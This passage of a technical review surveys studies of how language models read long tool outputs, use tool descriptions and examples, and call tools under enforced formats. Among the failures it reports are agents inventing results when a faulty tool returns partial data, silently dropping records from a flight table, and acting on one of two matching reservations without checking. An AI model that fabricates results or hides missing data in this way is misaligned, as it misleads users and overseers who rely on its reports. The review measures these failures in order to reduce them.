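| ToolACE-8B | 24% | 10% | 91% | 29% |
| BitAgent-8B | 49% | 28% | 87% | 32% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 15% | 5% | 82% | 4% |

The paper summarises the losses as 13% to 40%, but its scores vary much more widely. Llama-3.1-70B had no trouble at any length when the user had stated the fact, but usually failed when the fact was in a tool's output. The three smaller models in the table did better with tool outputs in short conversations but lost most of that ability in long ones. All six models in this experiment were open-weight, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models. Kate and colleagues did test GPT-4o on longer individual tool outputs, and its accuracy fell by only 7%.

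## Experiments on reading tool outputs

Experiments on reading tool outputs suggest that most models can find a single value in a long response but often fail when the answer depends on many records. In Kate and colleagues' *LongFuncEval*, GPT-4o lost little accuracy as outputs grew longer, but it answered only 69% of questions correctly when the output was 10,000 tokens long. A program makes fewer mistakes at searching and counting, as long as the model gives it the right instructions.

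### IBM's 1,298 questions

In October 2025, an IBM group published the most detailed study of this skill, *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025). The study uses real JSON responses from six web endpoints, which return data on hotels, hotel rooms, rental cars, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. The responses average from about 24,000 characters for rental cars to 74,000 for filings, or roughly 6,000 to 19,000 tokens. These are hard cases because they are much longer than typical outputs. The median tool in Microsoft's survey returned only 98 tokens.

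The questions fall into three types. Extraction asks for one value, filtering asks for every record that meets a condition, and aggregation combines records into a count, a minimum or an average. A small invented response can illustrate all three:

```json
{
  "total_matches": 41,
  "hotels": [
    {"name": "Harbour Inn", "price": "USD 95.00", "free_parking": true,
     "rooms": [{"type": "Twin", "area_m2": 18},
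               {"type": "Suite", "area_m2": 40}]},
    {"name": "Station Hotel", "price": "USD 120.00", "free_parking": false,
     "rooms": [{"type": "Twin", "area_m2": 16}]},
    {"name": "Park Lodge", "price": "USD 115.00", "free_parking": true,
     "rooms": [{"type": "Suite", "area_m2": 35}]}
  ]
}
```

| Type | Question | Answer | Questions in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | How large is the suite at Harbour Inn? | 40 | 580 |
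| Filtering | Which of these hotels have free parking? | Harbour Inn, Park Lodge | 394 |
| Aggregation | What is the average price of these hotels? | 110 | 324 |

Each prompt contained one tool response and one question, so the model did not have to choose a tool or make a call. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models along with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model either answered directly or wrote a Python function that the researchers ran on the tool response. They scored answers by exact match, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing, rounding and list order.

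### Direct answers and generated code

The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, first for direct answers and then for code.

| Model | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% / 65% | 42% / 50% | 60% / 72% |
| GPT-4o | 91% / 73% | 44% / 64% | 46% / 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90% / 81% | 32% / 64% | 61% / 84% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 31% / 78% | 0% / 60% | 58% / 89% |
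| Granite-3.3-8B | 86% / 43% | 16% / 18% | 36% / 32% |

Direct answers were better for extraction in 10 of the 15 models. Code was better for both filtering and aggregation in every model except Granite-3.3-8B and Mixtral-8x22B. To extract a value, a model only has to find and copy it, while code must follow the right path through the JSON. One filtering question asked for all the rooms with a rate below 112.89 dollars, which requires a comparison for every room. Models often got these comparisons wrong when they answered directly, but a single line of code does them all exactly.

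Part of code's advantage comes from the scoring. When answering directly, GPT-oss-120b got 58% of aggregation questions right but none of the 394 filtering questions, which is hard to explain as a failure to read. Models often added text that the prompt had forbidden, and exact-match scoring gave those answers no credit. In one group of about 500 questions, the correct answers averaged 6 characters, while answers from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,044. The researchers also limited outputs to 1,000 tokens, which could cut off a model that reasoned at length before answering.

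Kate, Rizk and colleagues also used a looser score that accepts any output containing the correct answer. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, direct answers beat code on this score for 8 of the 15 models in filtering and 10 in aggregation. But the looser score can overrate long outputs, because a page of reasoning about room prices may contain the right number by chance. The real advantage of code is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, especially for models that reason before they answer.

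A developer could use direct answers for extraction questions and code for everything else, but would have to sort the questions first. DeepSeek-V3, the best model at sorting, labelled 80% of them correctly. It mislabelled 31% of the extraction questions, which would probably have sent many of them to code, the weaker method for extraction.

The 1,298 questions come from only 50 templates, so they provide less evidence than 1,298 independent questions would. Each extraction template produced about 41 questions on average, so one confusing field name could affect dozens of results. Over 60% of the extraction questions also came from the hotel-room endpoint. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the 2026 studies below repeats the test with newer ones.

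### What a schema leaves out

Models that answered by writing code were more accurate when the prompt included a schema of the tool's response. The largest gains were about 12 points, with Claude Sonnet 4 rising from 62% to 74% overall and Granite-3.3-8B from 33% to 45%. The schema improved direct answers in fewer than half the models. The paper's introduction gives GPT-4o's best accuracy as 77%, but the highest score in the detailed results is 83%, by GPT-oss-120b with code and a schema. That model got 97% of aggregation questions right and 68% of filtering questions.

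A model can write code to process a tool's response after seeing only the schema, which is much shorter, and the code can then run on the full data. Kate, Rizk and colleagues found that every model did best when it saw the full response. Results were worse with a condensed version that kept one item from each list, and worse still with the schema alone.

The researchers explain the difference with a price field. Its schema said only that the price was a string, but every value began with "USD", as in the hotel example. A model that had not seen a value might expect "95.00" and write:

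```python
[h["name"] for h in data["hotels"] if float(h["price"]) < 110]
```

This line crashes on "USD 95.00" because Python cannot convert the text to a number. If the code instead compared the price with the text "110", it would return an empty list without an error, because "U" sorts after every digit, and the agent might report that no hotel was cheap enough. One sample record is enough to show the currency prefix, but other records may use a different currency or have no price.

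MCP's optional output schema is therefore useful but incomplete. A sample output in the tool's definition could show what values look like, as an input example does for arguments.

### Longer outputs and later records

*LongFuncEval* tested how the length of tool outputs affects accuracy, using 566 questions about five travel endpoints. It merged real responses into outputs of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, with each longer output beginning with the shorter one. Every question was about the first record. As the output grew, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, a relative loss of 7%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 74% to 35%, and Mistral-Large fell from 72% to 6%, a relative loss of 91%.

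Kate and colleagues then kept the output at 80,000 tokens and asked about each of the first eight records. Every model did better on the eighth record than on the first. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 61% to 65% and Mistral-Large's from 6% to 26%. The prompt placed the question after the data, so later records were closer to it. Since the length test asked only about the first record, some of the accuracy lost in that test probably came from the record's distance from the question. But Mistral-Large's best score at 80,000 tokens was still far below its 72% on short outputs, so distance within the first eight records explains only part of its loss.

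Order matters much less in a short list. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, gave five models a list of at most 50 file paths and asked which file contained the code behind a reported bug. Better sorting raised the share of lists with the right file at the top from 50% to about 70%, but accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points for every model and fell for two. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94% either way. A developer who can shorten an output may not also need to sort it.

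Neither IBM study found a clear relationship between accuracy and how deeply the answer was nested, but the comparison is weak because questions at different depths also differed in other ways. In a stronger test, the researchers removed everything from the response that the correct code did not need, which cut the average length from about 61,000 characters to 5,000. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. This is an upper limit on what trimming could achieve, because the researchers used the known answer to decide what to keep. Trimming made the outputs both shorter and simpler, so the test does not show which change helped more.

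Changing the notation can also shorten an output without removing any data. *Notation Matters* (2026) describes one compact format that used about half as many tokens for sensor data. It also cites an earlier test of 11 models and 9,649 trials, which found no significant difference in overall accuracy between YAML, Markdown, JSON and a compact format called TOON. Changes for individual models ranged from −7.7% to +2.7%. The task was to write database queries, so the result may not hold for reading long tool outputs.

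### Five kinds of misreading

A wrong answer about a tool's output can come from several different mistakes. Researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

| Misreading | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong field | A room's `name` in place of its `room_name` | Found in failures, but not counted |
| Wrong record | The area of a different type of room | Found in failures, but not counted |
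| Wrong unit or type | A percentage compared with a duration | Individual cases |
| Partial list taken as complete | Three hotels reported when 41 match | Controlled experiments |
| Error message taken as data | "No hotels found" after a rate-limit message | Related experiments only |

#### Wrong fields and wrong records

Kate, Rizk and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. In some, the model confused fields with similar meanings, such as the hotel-room endpoint's `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, which each hold a different value. In others, the model chose the right field but took it from the wrong record.

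A mistake about nesting can look like either kind. One tool response described a trip from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki. When asked for the arrival airport of flight 1406, the first leg, a model gave Stockholm's code instead of Helsinki's. The trip and each leg have their own `arrivalAirport` field, and the model had read the trip's.

The paper does not break down the 50 failures by kind. A direct answer to an extraction question can fail in only a few ways, mainly by using the wrong field or record or by breaking the format. GPT-4o failed 9% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 5%, so those are the upper limits on how often each model used the wrong field or record.

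#### Wrong units and types

The evidence on units consists of individual cases. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) reran 690 simulated office tasks on newer models. In one task, the agent had to act if engaged users had grown by a larger percentage than average session duration. Claude Opus 4.8 instead compared the percentage growth in users with the latest session duration itself. The request said only "more than average session duration", so the wording may be as much to blame as the model's reading of the data. Claude Fable 5 completed 98% of the tasks, so such mistakes must be rare in the best models on these tasks.

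#### Partial lists

The best evidence concerns partial lists. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 tasks in which a request could match two records. In one task, a user asks to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but the system has two reservations under that name. A careful agent would look at both and ask which one the user means. The table shows how often agents acted without doing this. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

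| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with the limit stated in the tool description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of 2 | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

In the second row, nothing in the output reveals the other record, so the tool is at fault. In the next three rows, the earlier agents mostly ignored warnings, and even an explicit count stopped only some of them. Most of them reported the count correctly when Zhao and colleagues asked for it separately, so they had read the number but did not act on it. The newest models always opened the second record when the output included a count. They responded much more reliably to a note in the output than to the same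 warning in the tool's description, so developers should put the warning in the output.

Real agents also have to fetch further pages of a long result. Petrova and colleagues studied logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. In these logs, 37% of calls to one tool returned more than 8,000 tokens, and no agent asked for the next part after receiving a shortened response. The finding did not hold in two other sets of logs, so it may depend on the software. Stopping early also may not be a mistake, since the first part may contain everything the agent needs.

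In WorkBench, stopping early did cause failures. Most of its search tools return at most five results, as their descriptions state. Styles and Miller report that frontier models that received five calendar events still occasionally assumed there were no more and answered from incomplete data. They do not give a rate.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents invented a result in up to 38% of runs when a faulty tool returned only part of its data, but tended to admit failure when a tool refused access outright. Most of the invented results began when the agent accepted the faulty data on first reading, before any retry.

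#### Errors taken as data

In Microsoft's survey, more than half of the results without an error flag appeared to describe an error in their text. It is still unknown how often models would mistake such text for data, but a test with deliberate faults gives some indication. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in each run. Some of these calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others returned a plausible but false result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

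The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a false result. They also reported one in 26.8% of runs without a deliberate fault, partly because the simulated tools produce some errors of their own. False results therefore raised the rate by only 32 percentage points, and explicit errors by 65. Model versions that reason before answering noticed faults 9.3 points less often than versions that don't.

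These results suggest that models usually notice an error message that is worded as one, but are less likely to notice that a search failed when the service returns an empty list. The 58.8% figure depends on more than reading ability, however, because some of the false values would have looked normal to anyone. If a hotel's price is changed from 95 to 120 dollars, nothing in the response shows that the new price is wrong.

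A program can catch some faults that a model misses, for example by comparing the stated number of matches with the number listed. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a language model that received the results of such a check flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of runs without one.

### Keeping the data out of the model's text

IBM has built its finding about code into a toolkit for developers. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a component that has a model write a short Python function for each JSON response, runs the function and passes only the result to the agent. This keeps the rest of the response out of the conversation, where it would take up space in every later turn. However, the component runs code that nobody has reviewed, and Kate, Rizk and colleagues advise running such code in an isolated environment.

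Another option is to write the function in advance and have the model supply only its arguments. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) compared this with direct reading in a commercial flight-search agent. In one version, the model received the full table of flights and wrote a new table after each request. In the other, the table stayed outside the model, and the model turned a request such as "only afternoon departures" into arguments for a fixed filter.

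Hoang isolated the effect of size by giving models only the first 5, 10 or more rows of results from six flight searches, with the same request each time. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the table itself, the table was entirely correct in 83% of runs with 5 rows and 6% with 100. The version with the filter was correct in all 93 runs. Stronger models handled more rows before failing. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped sharply before the input reached 10 rows, and Claude Haiku 4.5's did so between 10 and 25. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors up to 25 rows and was still correct in half of its runs with 198.

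In a broader test of 24 conversations, the version with the filter got 92.3% of turns right, and the version without it got 45.7%. The filtered version also took about 5 seconds per turn instead of 32. The scoring counts a whole table as wrong if one flight is missing. With partial credit, the scores rise to 98.2% and 82.7%. The test measures copying as well as reading, because a model could understand the table perfectly and still drop a row while writing out a hundred. Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the results cover only its flight data.

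Of 99 failed turns that Hoang checked, 96 contained only real flights but the wrong set of them. In one conversation, the model listed only 55 of 74 flights, then filtered those 55 instead of the original 74 at the next request. A user would have had no reason to suspect that 19 flights were missing, because the 55 listed were real. After a failed turn, the next one failed 72% of the time, compared with 31% after a correct turn. The model invented flights only when the search had returned nothing, and those tables had one or two rows on average.

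Programmatic tool calling also keeps most of the data away from the model, which receives only what its script prints. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared this method with ordinary tool calls on workplace tasks. Programmatic calling produced similar or slightly better results, and on one benchmark the model read about 45,000 fewer uncached input tokens per task. Agents that worked only through a command line did best overall. The comparison covers whole tasks, so it does not show how much of any improvement came from fewer misreadings.

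*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* reports gains from code, but its tools only return the arguments they receive, so the gains are not evidence about reading tool outputs. When a task needed the circumference of a circle for its next step, the model's script called the circumference tool and then calculated the value itself.

Moving the data out of the model's text changes the task from reading to writing correct code or arguments, which still requires understanding. The filter in Hoang's agent failed in 26 of 339 turns, and in 22 of those the model had given it the wrong arguments. A flight search needs only a few simple conditions, but with a filter as complicated as the one in Alibaba Cloud's route query, the model would face the same difficulties with nested arguments and special codes that ParamBench measures.

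## Trials of better descriptions and added examples

If a model misuses a parameter because nobody explained it, a better explanation should reduce the errors. Researchers have tested this by rewriting tool descriptions or adding examples and then rerunning the same tasks. Better descriptions usually help, but many tasks still fail. Gains from adding examples range from almost none to 65 percentage points.

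### Defects in 856 descriptions

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. They identified six components of a good description from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, such as tutorials, Reddit discussions and research papers. Three small language models scored every description from 1 to 5 on each component. The researchers counted an average score below 3 as a defect.

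| Component | What it should provide | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use it | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Known constraints and cases where it fails | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | The meaning of each parameter | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | Three or four sentences, or more for a complex tool | 79.1% |
| Examples | Correct uses of the tool | 77.9% |

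Overall, 97.1% of the tools had at least one defect. The full description of PayPal's `create_invoice`, for example, was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The 23 servers maintained by companies and other official organisations were not significantly better than the 80 maintained by the community.

Some of these defects are probably harmless. A weather tool described as "Current weather for one place" would probably have several defects under this scheme, but few models would have trouble calling it. The 56% with an unclear purpose are more worrying, because a model needs to know what a tool does to decide whether to use it.

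### A stock-price tool with unnamed dates

Hasan and colleagues use `get_historical_stock_prices`, a tool from a popular Yahoo Finance server, to illustrate the problem. Its description listed a `period` parameter and added, "Either use period parameter or use start and end". It did not give the exact names or format of the two date parameters.

In the researchers' scenario, a user asks, "What happened around last March?" The model cannot tell how to write a date range, so it uses `period` and gets several years of prices. A modified version of the server names the parameters `start_date` and `end_date` and gives their format as yyyy-mm-dd. The two versions might lead to calls like these:

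```json
{"ticker": "CRM", "period": "5y"}
{"ticker": "CRM", "start_date": "2025-03-01", "end_date": "2025-04-01"}
```

Both calls are valid, and either might give the user a correct answer. But the first returns far more data, which makes the answer slower and more expensive. The scenario is an illustration without measurements, and the modified server may have changed the tool's parameters as well as its text. Still, it shows how a missing name can lead a model to choose a worse argument without causing an error.

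### Rewriting the descriptions

Hasan and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions of the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six fields. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a first draft of each description. To avoid invented examples, the researchers tried the tools on real requests, including, for each tool, at least one request that should return an error or nothing. For instance, a request for Salesforce's share price on a single day returned nothing because the stock-price tool needs a range of dates. GPT-4.1-mini then used the logs to add examples and limitations to the descriptions.

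Four models attempted the tasks with the new descriptions. A task counted as a success only if it passed every automatic check, and each task had 3.3 checks on average.

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps, original | Steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
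| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain across the four models was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. Results worsened in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and field. Judging by the percentages, three of these declines were one task each. The largest was about five tasks in web search, where the researchers had also switched to a different search server.

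The evidence for the extra steps is weak. For the first three models in the table, Hasan and colleagues took the original results from the benchmark's earlier paper, so other differences between the two sets of runs may have affected the comparison. Qwen3-Next-80B was the only model they ran with both sets of descriptions. With the new ones, it gained a statistically significant 5.6 points and used 26% fewer steps. However, its new descriptions had to be shortened to fit its context window, so they covered each tool's purpose, guidelines and limitations but left out the parameter explanations and examples.

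Qwen3-Next-80B's gain therefore did not come from the component meant to explain parameters, although usage guidelines can also help with arguments. For example, the new guidelines for the stock-price tool included advice to set `end_date` a day later than expected. In another test on finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 67.5% of the time when descriptions contained only the purpose and guidelines, and 40% when they contained only the purpose and parameter explanations. It had also scored 40% with the original descriptions in the earlier paper.

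These results suggest that sparse documentation causes some failures but not most of them. The three judge models gave the rewritten descriptions median scores close to 5, yet no model completed 30% of the tasks. The same criteria guided both the rewriting and the scoring, so a description may score high and still lack what a model needs. The benchmark also scores whole tasks, so the results do not show how many wrong arguments the new descriptions prevented.

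### Conflicting results for examples

Hasan and colleagues also tested the rewritten descriptions without their examples, in five combinations of model and field.

| Field and model | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-4.1 | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Location, GPT-4.1 | 31.0% | 26.7% |
| Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| 3D design, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 21.1% | 21.1% |
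| Web search, GLM-4.5 | 18.2% | 12.7% |

Removing the examples caused no statistically significant loss, but each combination had only 19 to 55 tasks, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Across all combinations, the percentages imply a drop from 57 to 52 completed tasks out of 192. This result is equally consistent with a small benefit from examples and with no benefit.

The effect was far larger in IBM's test, where error-free runs rose from 11% to 76% when the definition included a sample call. Anthropic launched input examples in November 2025 with the post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). According to a copy of the post, *advanced tool use*, examples raised accuracy from 72% to 90% "on complex parameter handling" in internal tests. The sentence giving these figures does not identify the model, the tools or the number of test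 calls, so outsiders cannot check the result or judge how widely it applies.

The post illustrates what examples can add to a schema. One sample call for a ticket-tracking tool includes the label `feature-request` and a reporter with the ID `USR-67890`. Another contains only a title. A schema might specify only that the label and ID are optional strings. The samples also show how the company writes its labels and IDs, and that a simple ticket does not need them.

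Kumar (2026), in *Meta-Tool*, tested examples and documentation separately and together on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks. The table gives average success rates.

| | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 3.5% | 42.0% |
| With documentation | 25.5% | 47.0% |

Kumar reports that examples add 21.5 points when the model already has documentation, and documentation adds 5 when it already has examples. Alone, examples added 38.5 points and documentation added 22. Their benefits therefore overlap, and the value of either depends heavily on what else the model has to read.

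### Possible reasons for the conflict

The overlap between examples and written descriptions could explain much of the difference between IBM's result and Hasan and colleagues'. IBM added a sample call to an ordinary tool definition. When Hasan and colleagues removed examples, their descriptions still included newly written guidelines and explanations of every parameter, which probably covered much of what the examples showed.

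Another possible reason is that some tools follow conventions a model has never seen. In Kumar's test, examples raised success from 24% to 64% on queries to large enterprise databases, but only from 50% to 54% on tasks in bash, a widely used command language. A model can learn bash from public text, but not a company's private column names. MCP-Universe includes familiar services such as Yahoo Finance and Google Maps, which may be why examples made little difference there.

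Examples can also raise scores by showing the model an unfamiliar convention of the test itself. On Gorilla, a benchmark that covers popular programming libraries, examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's success rate from 2% to 38%. The libraries are public, but the scoring was strict about format, and every remaining failure was a format error. Some of IBM's gain may have the same cause, because the same generator produced its sample calls and reference answers.

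The age of the models explains less. IBM's gain came from a mid-2024 model, and three examples in the prompt helped much newer models only a little on ParamBench. But those models gained much more from examples on BFCL, so new models can evidently still benefit.

Some models may do worse with examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises developers to prompt its reasoning models differently from its GPT models. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) studied prompting in general rather than tool calls. The best number of examples ranged from zero to eight, and two of the five models did best with none. Neither source shows how adding examples to a complex tool's definition affects a current reasoning model.

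Whether a trial scores single calls or whole tasks probably matters too. IBM scored single calls, so every corrected argument could turn a failure into a success. In a longer task, the agent may still fail later for an unrelated reason, which hides the improvement. It may also recover from a bad argument by trying again, so the example saves a step but does not change the result.

No study has varied the conventions, the model's age and the length of the task while keeping the tools the same. The explanation that fits the most results is that examples help when they supply information missing from the rest of the definition. If so, they would be more useful for a thinly documented enterprise interface than for a well-described public tool.

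A few examples still cannot document a large interface because, as Yu and colleagues point out, examples cover only the cases they show. If a tool needs an extra field for one type of connection, a sample call for another type won't show that rule. Faulty examples can also lower success rates. When Kumar put errors in two of the five examples, the rate fell from 38% to 14% on Gorilla and from 64% to 56% on the enterprise databases.

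### What vendors advise

Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance." The guide recommends at least three or four sentences per tool. Its example of a poor description is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The better version states which exchanges the tool covers, that prices are in US dollars, when to use the tool, and that it returns no other information about the company.

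In an earlier guide, Anthropic told developers to "prioritize descriptions over examples". Its current guide still puts descriptions first but suggests input examples for tools with complex inputs, nested objects or strict formats. An example of a complex nested object takes only about 100 to 200 tokens.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* suggests describing a tool as if to a new colleague, explaining the specialised terms and query formats that an experienced colleague would already know. It also recommends precise names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to web searches until Anthropic improved the search tool's description.

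This advice reflects experience with real products, but without enough data to count as independent evidence. Hasan and colleagues based their six components partly on Anthropic's guidance, so the high defect rate cannot confirm that the guidance is right. Anthropic recommends combining related operations into one tool with an `action` parameter, but in Liu and colleagues' controlled experiment, merging related functions in a similar way often lowered scores. Claude may handle merged tools better than the models they tested, but a developer should test the change first.

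### Automatic rewriting

Rewriting hundreds of descriptions by hand takes time, so several groups have automated it. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Microsoft team, tested this on a workplace chat agent that chooses among nine skills, such as email and calendar scheduling. A language model was shown requests that the agent had sent to the wrong skill and rewrote the description once. The average F1 for choosing skills was 79.2% with the automatic rewrites and 79.4% with descriptions tuned by people. For one skill, manual tuning took two hours and the automatic process took under four minutes.

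The close match is partly due to the test's design, which replaced one description at a time and left the other eight unchanged. A description written from the skill's name alone, with no information about errors, still led to an average of 78.4%. On a public benchmark with a short, fixed list of tools, the same kind of rewrite lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Zhou and colleagues measured only the choice of skill, not the arguments.

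Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a small model to improve tool descriptions without running the tools. In one example, an agent was asked about Newton's law of gravitation and used a tool that finds a publication's year. It searched for "Law of Universal Gravitation", but when the description said that the tool needed a full title, the agent supplied *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

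With the new descriptions, GPT-4.1's completion rate on multi-step requests rose from 33.5% to 44.6%, but its score on single-step requests rose only from 59.2% to 60.7%. Small improvements at each step can add up over several steps. On BFCL, no model gained more than 2.4 points. GPT-4.1 was in both tests, so newer models alone don't explain the smaller gains on BFCL. In the multi-step test, a step counted as correct if the agent chose the right tool and the call ran successfully, so the scoring can miss a wrong value that the service accepts.

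A rewriting model can also make up rules. The developer of a tool that rates how walkable a place is had copied a parameter's description from a film database. Guo and colleagues' model, which had only the schema to work from, replaced it with a plausible list of accepted values. They warn that their method may sometimes invent limits that the real service does not enforce, and they have not measured how often this happens. A developer who knows the service should check the new text before using it.

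*DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs to revise tool documentation. A language model receives the failed run, the correct answer and the current documentation, then adds, removes or rewrites parts of the documentation. The system tests the new version on other requests. On 74 tools, average task success rose by 96% relative to the original documentation, though relative gains look large when the starting score is low. The test requests came from the same two benchmarks as the requests used for rewriting, so the new documentation may suit those benchmarks better than real work.

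Lu and colleagues also tested whether one style of documentation suits every model. They added or removed 17 kinds of information, one at a time, for GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Twelve of the changes helped some of these models and hurt others. Chance alone would produce about 13 such mixed results, so this is weak evidence that each model needs its own documentation.

The choice of rewriting model made a clearer difference. A GPT-4o agent completed 21% of data-analysis requests when GPT-4o had rewritten the documentation and 56% when Claude Haiku 4.5 had. With Claude's version, the agent chose exactly the right set of tools for 94% of requests, so many of the remaining failures must have come from how it used the tools. Lu and colleagues attribute some failures to causes that documentation cannot fix, such as poor planning and requests that leave out necessary information.

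## Trials of enforced formats, error messages and training

Besides improving documentation, a developer can restrict the model's output to a set format, send it error messages, or train it further. Enforcing the format removes most malformed calls, but newer models make few of those. Training has raised small models' scores considerably, though less on complex tools than on simple ones.

### Validity and accuracy under constrained decoding

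Constrained decoding can remove misplaced brackets, wrong types and invented names. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much this helps on BFCL, scoring format and correctness separately for four families of models. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, so enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid outputs by 15.5 percentage points but accuracy by only 5.5. If enforcement changed nothing else, about a third of the repaired calls were right, and the rest had the wrong function or arguments.

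*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples in which enforcing the schema corrected a misspelled argument name and a call to a function that did not exist. In three other examples, the call obeyed the schema but still failed. One gave a location in a different form from the reference answer, "Mariposa, CA", though a real service might have accepted it. Another used a permitted code but not the expected one, and the third left out an optional city that the model could have inferred.

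*Brief Is Better* (2026) describes a narrower constraint, which forces the model to name one of the available functions. With no reasoning beforehand, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose the wrong function 24.5% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model 9.5% of the time. After 32 tokens of reasoning, both always chose the right function, but only about 63% of their calls were correct because the rest had wrong arguments. The larger model got 83% of calls right when the prompt steered it to a function instead of the decoder forcing the name, so the way the decoder did this may have caused some of the argument errors.

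Enforcing a format can also hide errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that constraints on small models do harm when they turn a visible formatting error into a correctly formatted wrong answer. A program can detect a malformed reply and retry, but it will run a wrong call that is well formed. Some scores also miss these errors. The function-calling score in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) gives half its credit for the right function and half for including the required parameters, so a call can get full marks even if every value is wrong.

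### What strict modes leave out

Providers' strict modes enforce different parts of JSON Schema. The table compares the limits in OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides, both titled *Structured outputs*.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional parameters | Marked as required, with null allowed | Up to 24 per request, across all strict tools |
| Minimum and maximum for a number | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Not supported |
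| Length limits for a list | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Fields that the schema does not name | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Size | 10 levels of nesting and 5,000 properties per schema | 20 strict tools per request, plus a limit on the compiled grammar |

Neither guide lists `if` and `then` among the supported keywords, although MCP now allows them in tool definitions. A developer can sometimes express a conditional dependency with `anyOf`, which lists alternative shapes. For a cloud connection, one shape could have the type "VBR" and a `peerInfo` object, and another could have a different type and no `peerInfo`. But OpenAI does not allow `anyOf` at the top level of a schema, so top-level parameters that depend on each other must be nested inside another object.

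Enterprise tools can exceed these limits. Fifteen of the route query's 16 top-level parameters are optional, so two such tools would exceed Anthropic's limit of 24. A tool with 41 parameters, like the largest in IBM's test, could exceed it on its own. Anthropic suggests reserving strict mode for tools where schema violations cause real problems.

Strict mode can introduce mistakes. If a tool lets users attach their own tags to a server, the schema cannot list the keys in advance. Anthropic's Python and TypeScript software sends such a field as an object with no listed keys. Claude can then return only an empty object, and the tags would disappear without triggering an error. Anthropic recommends using a list of key-value pairs instead. Claude may also change the capitalization of a fixed code without triggering an error, so a service that distinguishes "Topic" from "topic" could reject the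 value.

OpenAI and Anthropic reject schemas that contain unsupported rules. For structured replies, most of Anthropic's software development kits move an unsupported limit, such as a minimum of 100, into the field's description before sending the schema, and the model has to read it there like any other instruction. Google's Gemini silently ignores unsupported properties, according to a comparison that dottxt, a competing provider, last checked in February 2026. A developer could therefore believe a rule is in force when it isn't.

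Databricks' guide *Structured outputs* limits a schema to 64 keys and warns that heavy nesting lowers output quality, but it gives no measurements. Liu and colleagues found little harm from one level of nesting, so the warning may matter mainly for deeper schemas.

### A field placed one level too high

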